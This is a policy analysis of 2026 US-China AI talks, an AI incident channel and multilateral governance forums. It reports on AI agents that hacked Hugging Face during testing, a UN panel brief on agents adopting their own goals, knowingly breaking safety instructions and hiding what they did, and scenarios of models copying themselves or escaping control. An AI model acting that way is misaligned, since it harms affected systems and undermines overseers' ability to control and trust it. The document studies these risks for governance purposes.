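President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the visit as the first of four meetings expected between Trump and Xi that year. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

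Officials took another four months to hold the meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first US-Chinese dialogue on AI under Trump. A few days before the meeting, Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks". On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

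China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge (CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Responsibility for the AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who went to Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The tariff negotiators have more access to their leaders and more to offer in a bargain, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks.

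Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols so that the two sides would agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The table compares the two lists. It relies on Berkowitz and on Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) for the contents of the American fact sheet, and takes the Chinese text from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

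| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
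| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two governments used different names but described nearly the same thing, so the dialogue and the channel count as agreed, like the Lima statement. AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is separate from the AI channel but might matter more if an AI accident looked like an attack.

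### Why "super intelligence" is not ASI

The two countries agreed to discuss AI in general, not ASI specifically. The American text says "super intelligence", but this is Trump's name for AI in general, which he had also used in a speech to the United Nations earlier in September. The Chinese text states the same commitments using the ordinary word "AI", and Chinese officials were still using that word in November. Even if both governments had meant ASI, they would only have agreed to exchange views on it. Neither text forbids any kind of system or requires a government to restrain its companies.

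Bessent's later remarks also suggest that he was talking about current AI. He spoke of "military decisions that SI makes" in the present tense, which fits current AI but not a system that doesn't exist.

The wording could still cause trouble, because if negotiators ever discuss a limit on ASI, they will need a definition that distinguishes it from everything else the American government calls by almost the same name. At least either side could raise the subject without changing the dialogue's terms, because its scope is broad.

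### Trump's reluctance and the companies' accord

Trump agreed to the alert system in September. But he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The payoff model would predict this reluctance from a leader who expects to win and does not think the danger is very large.

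According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A treaty with inspectors and an international technical body would be hard to reconcile with that position. A purely bilateral deal might be easier, because Kratsios also endorsed diplomacy on the technology.

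At home, the administration preferred to let AI companies restrain themselves. Bessent told CNBC that AI developers must take responsibility for their products and could slow their research whenever they liked. He blamed OpenAI's management, rather than "a group of agents", for an incident in which runaway agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The "morally binding" accord that AI executives and Trump signed around the end of September follows the same approach, since it leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Companies can start such work long before a treaty takes effect, but the accord did not come out of the US-Chinese talks and gives China very little. If an American company abandoned it, Washington would not have broken any promise to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have no right to ask what had happened.

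### What the two sides wanted from November

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that people involved in the Chinese negotiations felt they had too little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. It also proposes giving more countries a say.

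This agenda is practical, and its last point about reporting is ambitious, because a consequence for failing to report would make reporting more like an obligation than a courtesy. However, the account is not an official statement of China's position.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

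Testing is a promising subject because a test that both countries use can later serve as a warning sign for both. It is also sensitive, since a country that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities may reveal which of its models have them. Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, but not of letting either side examine the other's models.

Trade still took up much of the officials' time. He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative on 6 November. The Chinese record, Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026), contains a protest against recent American economic restrictions but does not mention AI.

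### Shenzhen, and a promise that only one side reported

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip controls. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

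The next day, when Trump was announcing "joint guardrails", Bessent described something more specific on CNBC. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives the promise three times in slightly different terms:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes;
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
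- no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would prohibit a drone from choosing an individual target by itself. The other two would allow it if a person had approved the larger operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement, because a person who only presses a button after a machine has chosen the target is still involved. A treaty would have to settle these questions.

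China's record of the Shenzhen meeting does not confirm the military promise. Xi's sentence about human control states a general aim and does not mention weapons or military operations. This is compatible with Bessent's account, since governments often leave agreed points out of a short record. But unlike the Lima statement, the promise does not appear in both governments' texts. Until China publishes something similar, the safest reading is that the promise is an American description of what the leaders agreed.

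Even if confirmed, the promise would do little about ASI because it concerns how armed forces use AI. Developers could keep it while making their models much more capable. That may be why Trump found it acceptable after resisting limits in September. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

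### Whether the dialogue met, and who runs the channel

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Both governments had called it the "next exchange", so they apparently counted the New York meeting as the first. Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, but neither China's record of that meeting nor his CNBC remarks afterwards describe a separate session. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round. Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session, or they may have delayed the round.

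The September texts also do not specify which office on either side would send or receive warnings through the channel. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told the reporter to ask the responsible department, without naming it (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Since He and Bessent lead the talks, the commerce ministry and the US Treasury are plausible candidates, but neither is an obvious place to send an urgent overnight warning about an AI agent loose on a foreign network.

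The next chance to settle this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report published on 5 December, quotes Trump as expecting Xi to attend. The tariff cuts and the tariff truce have also been left for that meeting, so the leaders will have to divide their attention between trade and AI.

### What an incident channel can and cannot do

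An incident channel can help a government tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank's computers, and Chinese officials at first think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning after 90% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate attacks, when the warning would be a cover story.

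If a warning arrives, the chance that the break-in was deliberate falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

If no warning arrives, the probability Chinese officials should assign to a deliberate attack rises to about 88%. The channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, which is dangerous if the United States is silent only because the company has not yet reported the accident. Even New York's 72-hour deadline for such reports is far longer than an agent needs to do damage. And if the United States also sent a warning after every deliberate attack, Chinese officials would learn almost nothing from a warning.

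A warning can also include useful instructions for the receiving government, such as to disconnect a network, look for copies of a stolen model, or fix the flaw that an agent was using. Checking whether such a flaw exists requires little trust between the two governments.

The AI channel depends on the two countries agreeing what to report. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no comparable published rule. According to Stan, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian wants reports whenever a model escapes or goes out of control. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did no harm, Yuyuan Tantian's rule would clearly require a report, but the American proposal might not.

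A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. If political leaders can refuse to use a channel to show displeasure, it may fail during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

The channel cannot verify that either side is keeping to a limit, since each reports only what it chooses to, and a government with a promising secret project would have every reason not to disclose it. The channel also helps only after something has gone wrong. If an ASI had already escaped human control, a warning might come too late.

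American developers usually reach new abilities first, so the United States would probably give China most of the early warnings. China would benefit by learning about dangers before its own models could cause them, which could make American officials reluctant to say much. The reports might do more for an eventual treaty by changing minds about the danger, because a government's account of several alarming accidents it had suffered would be better evidence than a rival's warnings.

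### The scientists' talks

Scientists and former officials have been holding talks for longer than the governments have. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. These are called track-two dialogues because the participants do not speak for their governments and can discuss ideas that officials would have to reject.

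The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings also hosted a public discussion in October 2026, which China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered. The scientists' best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. They have agreed on much more than the governments have:

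- **Beijing, March 2024:** No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists also drew red lines against AI that seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceives its makers about these abilities.
- **Venice, September 2024:** Governments should prepare for AI emergencies together. National authorities would register models, report incidents, and agree on warning signs and plans for responding to them.
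- **Shanghai, July 2025:** Governments should set red lines that others can verify, and developers should show that their systems are safe before deploying them.

The Beijing red line against AI self-improvement is much closer to a limit on ASI than anything in the official talks. If governments enforced it, they would block the feedback loop that could turn AGI into ASI.

A sceptic would say the scientists could agree because they had nothing to give up. They did not control any chips or answer to voters. Many of them were also worried about AI before they met, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the two countries would accept.

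It is hard to show that the scientists influenced either government. The incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, but also the Cold War hotline, which many officials would have thought of without help. Xi's phrase in Shenzhen about human control also sounds like the scientists' statements, but China's government was already using almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

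The dialogues have probably helped in less visible ways. People who have argued for years about what "loss of control" means can draft a definition quickly when officials ask for one. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun working together on what the two countries could verify, a question neither government has publicly taken up.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Chinese officials and scholars have generally sounded hopeful. In September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) says the May summit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs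 in September, but the outside analysts it cited also saw value in regular contact and thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Sceptics of the talks question each side's motives. CSIS reads Xi's conduct in May as an effort to gain time and hold off new tariffs and export controls. Chinese commentators have a similar theory about Washington, that it asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times (2026)). *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, expects future meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina, were also unsure how much the new channels would deliver.

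Both suspicions could be correct, since each government may expect to get better terms by waiting. Talking requires little of either government, so the talks are poor evidence that either wants a limit. The two sides have not exchanged any concessions on AI. China takes part in the dialogue as an equal, but the United States has tightened its chip controls during the talks.

There is more reason for optimism than in 2024, when the Geneva talks stopped after one meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and both governments have put the channel in writing. The two sides could now name the offices that run the channel, publish a short list of incidents to report, and hold a test call, none of which would weaken either side's position in the race. If they cannot take these steps in Miami or soon afterwards, there is little reason to expect them to agree on inspections.

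## How the multilateral forums compare with the bilateral talks

The bilateral talks include only the United States and China, so every other government has to discuss AI elsewhere. There are about ten other forums and initiatives. Some are run by the UN, groups of rich countries or China, and others are groups of governments that sign joint statements. Some include both superpowers, but none has produced a limit on how capable AI may become.

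### The UN dialogue and the scientific panel

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in 2025 and limited it to non-military AI. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but governments do not negotiate a text, so the Dialogue creates no new obligations. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

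Governments agreed on little in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The three scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. They think access to the technology is the only theme that could lead to real commitments.

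Weaker states are also most likely to get training and equipment from the Dialogue. Xinhua's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026) quotes Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN scientific panel, who said developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards. He presented China as the country helping them. Such help would be useful to these countries, but it would not slow anyone's progress towards ASI.

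The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to the subject of ASI. The Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Researchers had long warned that control could fail if an AI had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

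The panel accepted that OpenAI had neglected basic security, which is roughly how Bessent explained the incident. But it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better management would solve the problem if Bessent's explanation is complete, but if the panel is right, it would help and still might not be enough for more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

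Governments without frontier developers could not easily have produced such an analysis themselves. But the panel's independence is disputed. The journalist Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. A government that dislikes the panel's conclusions can now cite Ahmed's reporting as a reason to ignore them.

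### What leaders said in September 2026

The UN's annual debate opened the day after the panel released its brief. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. He compared calls to regulate AI with calls for regulation over climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also asked people to call AI "super intelligence".

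Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks, and had proposed a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage those risks. He noted that Cold War rivals had also recognised a need to manage a shared danger to their existence, according to iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날* (2026), a South Korean report. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open frontier model, saying that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

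A day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with the president's position, since American companies were asking the UN for a kind of oversight that their own government had just rejected.

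Finland and Norway published the week's most specific proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Its signatories were leaders of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the Netherlands. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

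That last request is the closest any large group of governments has come to the subject of an ASI agreement. It resembles the warning signs that Wagman wants the United States and China to agree on. But "explore creating" doesn't commit anyone to create anything, and meeting after AI crosses a threshold doesn't stop AI from crossing it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 signatory countries by the next day. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

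Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that published his response under a headline about world leaders calling to "rein in superintelligence race". The headline goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian text, which is about frontier models and does not mention superintelligence. Aguirre also asked for more than the leaders did. He wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

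### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The leaders' summits on AI began as meetings about extreme risks. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

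At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this is the strictest promise to come out of the summits, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them.

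Later summits covered broader subjects and became less relevant to ASI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects such as shared tools and research networks. India and other developing countries had gained influence over the agenda and used it to focus the summits on what they needed most.

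Macron tried to return the focus to AI safety with a smaller meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026, which produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

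The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of test methods and results, and a shared way of classifying incidents. The developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut down a model "including during training and internal use". This commitment is notable because it covers systems that market rules do not. The French group CeSIA nonetheless considers the text too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The criticism has some merit, because the declaration does not specify when a developer would have to use the shutdown mechanism, or what would happen if it failed to do so.

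Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so an agreement there would mean much more than one among the nine governments in Paris, but it would also be much harder to reach.

### The safety institutes, the G7 and the OECD

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members have tested models together to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same test. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The network makes no rules, but an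 agreement that depends on tests would need joint testing methods like these. Kenya's membership gives one African government direct access to the technical work.

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. Companies that follow the code test their models for dangers, report incidents and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects the companies' reports, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. More than 50 countries have joined a group that supports the process, but the G7 wrote the code.

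The OECD also adopted general principles on AI in 2019. A few weeks later the G20, including China, accepted principles drawn from them. The OECD's definition of an AI system now appears, with small changes, in both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Work by a small group can therefore spread to states outside it and end up in binding law. But a definition is easy to copy, and no limit on development has spread in this way.

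### A treaty with three large exceptions

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only treaty in this group that creates legal duties about AI in general. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, assess and reduce the risks, and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not. A state takes on these duties only by ratifying the treaty, which enters into force after five ratifications, including three by Council members. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but American ratification seems unlikely for now, given Trump's speech in September.

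Even full ratification would do little about ASI, because negotiators left out the activities that matter most:

- Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

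A government that called an ASI project a matter of national security would have a good argument that the convention did not apply to it, and so would a company that kept its system in the laboratory. Weaker states that join get an equal place in the meetings of the parties, and Uruguay, for instance, signed in 2025, but the treaty they would have a say over does not cover frontier development.

### China's new organisation

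China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

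The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no limits on development and no inspections, but it is a state news agency's short report on a Chinese initiative, so it is weak evidence of how the organisation will work. Poorer members could reasonably hope to receive Chinese models, training and equipment. China would gain a forum that it hosts and that the United States has not joined. If the United States wanted a worldwide agreement, it would be unlikely to accept this organisation as the place to run it.

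Membership doesn't seem to commit a country to one side, however. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call.

### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's intervention, for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons already exist and are a much narrower subject than ASI. The treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, and five protocols on particular weapons, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. If states cannot open binding negotiations on autonomous weapons, they would probably find it no easier to open them on ASI.

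In September 2026 an expert group adopted by consensus a report with elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. More than 70 states then said they were ready to negotiate a binding text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). By the middle of the review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure includes states that were merely open to negotiating, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

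The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main proposal shrank during the week:

1. A clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put the main words in dispute. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate".
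3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
5. By 3:30, Russia's objections had turned "negotiate" into "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions.

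The conference therefore failed to open treaty negotiations. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks its supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere.

Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The size of the majority persuaded neither country, much as large majorities on nuclear weapons and landmines did not bring in the main powers. The promise on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen also calls for caution, because the next day his government's delegation was helping to weaken a mandate on the same subject.

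These talks are an imperfect test because armies are already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, and Russia is unlikely to accept limits in the middle of a war. Fear of losing control of ASI would also give a country a selfish reason for restraint that autonomous drones do not. Still, the talks show how little a forum can do when a major power lacks such a reason.

### The forums side by side

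| Forum | Members | Legal force | Subject, and whether it covers ASI | Main result by December 2026 | What weaker states can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; nearly 170 states took part | None | Non-military AI; not ASI in particular | One session and a summary | A seat, and help with access to AI |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Evidence on AI; covers loss of control | A preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face incident | Independent analysis |
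| Leaders' summits | From 28 countries in 2023 to more than 80 in 2026 | None | Extreme risks at first, later mostly benefits | Declarations and company promises | Influence over the agenda |
| Network of institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States | None | Testing of advanced models | Joint tests | Technical knowledge, for the few that belong |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | None | Conduct of developers; not ASI | A code, principles and company reports | Rules to copy, with little say in writing them |
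| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the United States and the EU | Binding after ratification, once in force | Human rights; exempts defence, security and much research | A treaty text | An equal vote among the parties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders, including China and Russia | An agreement between states; no reported limits on AI | Cooperation and development; not ASI | A founding agreement | Probably Chinese technology and training |
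| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None | Frontier AI, including capability thresholds | A proposal for an institution | A place among its sponsors |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | None | Frontier AI, including loss of control | Plans for shared tests and incident reports | Access to test results |
| Conventional weapons convention | 128 parties, including both superpowers | Binding for states that accept a protocol | Autonomous weapons; not ASI | A two-year mandate without "negotiate" | A veto |
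| US-China dialogue | Two | None | All AI risks; ASI could come up | An agreed incident channel | Equal standing for China, no seat for others |

The table shows a fairly clear trade-off between reaching the developers who might build ASI and giving a say to the other countries it would affect. The bilateral talks can do only the first, and the UN Dialogue only the second. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier development, while a treaty without them would cover very little.

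The trade-off remains even when the superpowers join a broad forum. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, endorsed the one from New Delhi and belong to the weapons convention. They accepted texts that restricted nothing, and the United States joined Russia in resisting the one text that might have led to restrictions. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty, which exempts national security, defence and most research. There are exceptions to this pattern, as the United States refused even the mild Paris statement of February 2025. No forum in the table combines broad membership, binding force and authority over frontier development.

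The Paris Declaration tries to solve the problem another way, by signing up companies directly. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is in the United States, so their promises cover systems that the nine governments could not regulate. But companies can withdraw such promises at any time, and the US government could order them to keep test results secret.

### Several routes, or a choice of the weakest

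Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions without a clear hierarchy a regime complex. Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that regime complexes tend to favour powerful states, which can choose the forum that suits them and have the staff to follow every forum. Robert Keohane and David Victor, writing about climate policy in 2011, were more hopeful. They thought a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily than a single treaty and let governments make progress on one part of a problem while another was stuck.

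Some evidence from AI supports Drezner's view. In 2027 a small foreign ministry could have to follow the UN Dialogue in New York, two years of weapons talks in Geneva, the G20 and the next leaders' summit, as well as the Shanghai organisation if it has joined. For more than a decade, states that oppose a treaty have also been able to point to the process under the weapons convention. Signatures are harder to interpret. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration but were not among the first to back the Finnish-Norwegian call, which proposes a new institution. That might mean they preferred the weaker text, but Germany, Australia and Singapore were early backers of the call and did not sign the declaration, and some leaders may not have been at the meeting.

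The strongest evidence on the other side is that states have moved negotiations out of a blocked forum before. In 1996 the parties to the same weapons convention agreed only to restrict landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they finished in about a year. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have a similar option. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold talks on these weapons in New York, and Russia could not veto that decision.

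A ban without the United States and China would be much less useful for limiting ASI, because its members would have almost nothing of their own to give up. Closing the weaker forums would not help either, because the United States could refuse a limit in a single world organisation as easily as it did at the UN in September.

The multilateral forums are more promising than the bilateral talks for the parts of an agreement that do not need a superpower's consent at the start. The US-Chinese incident channel has no published rule on what to report, while the signatories in Paris have promised to work on a common classification of incidents. The network of institutes is comparing tests, and the UN panel has already defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Washington and Beijing could adopt any of this work without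 joining the body that produced it, much as the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Middle powers would then have written part of the agreement, but they would still have no say over whether the two governments signed it.
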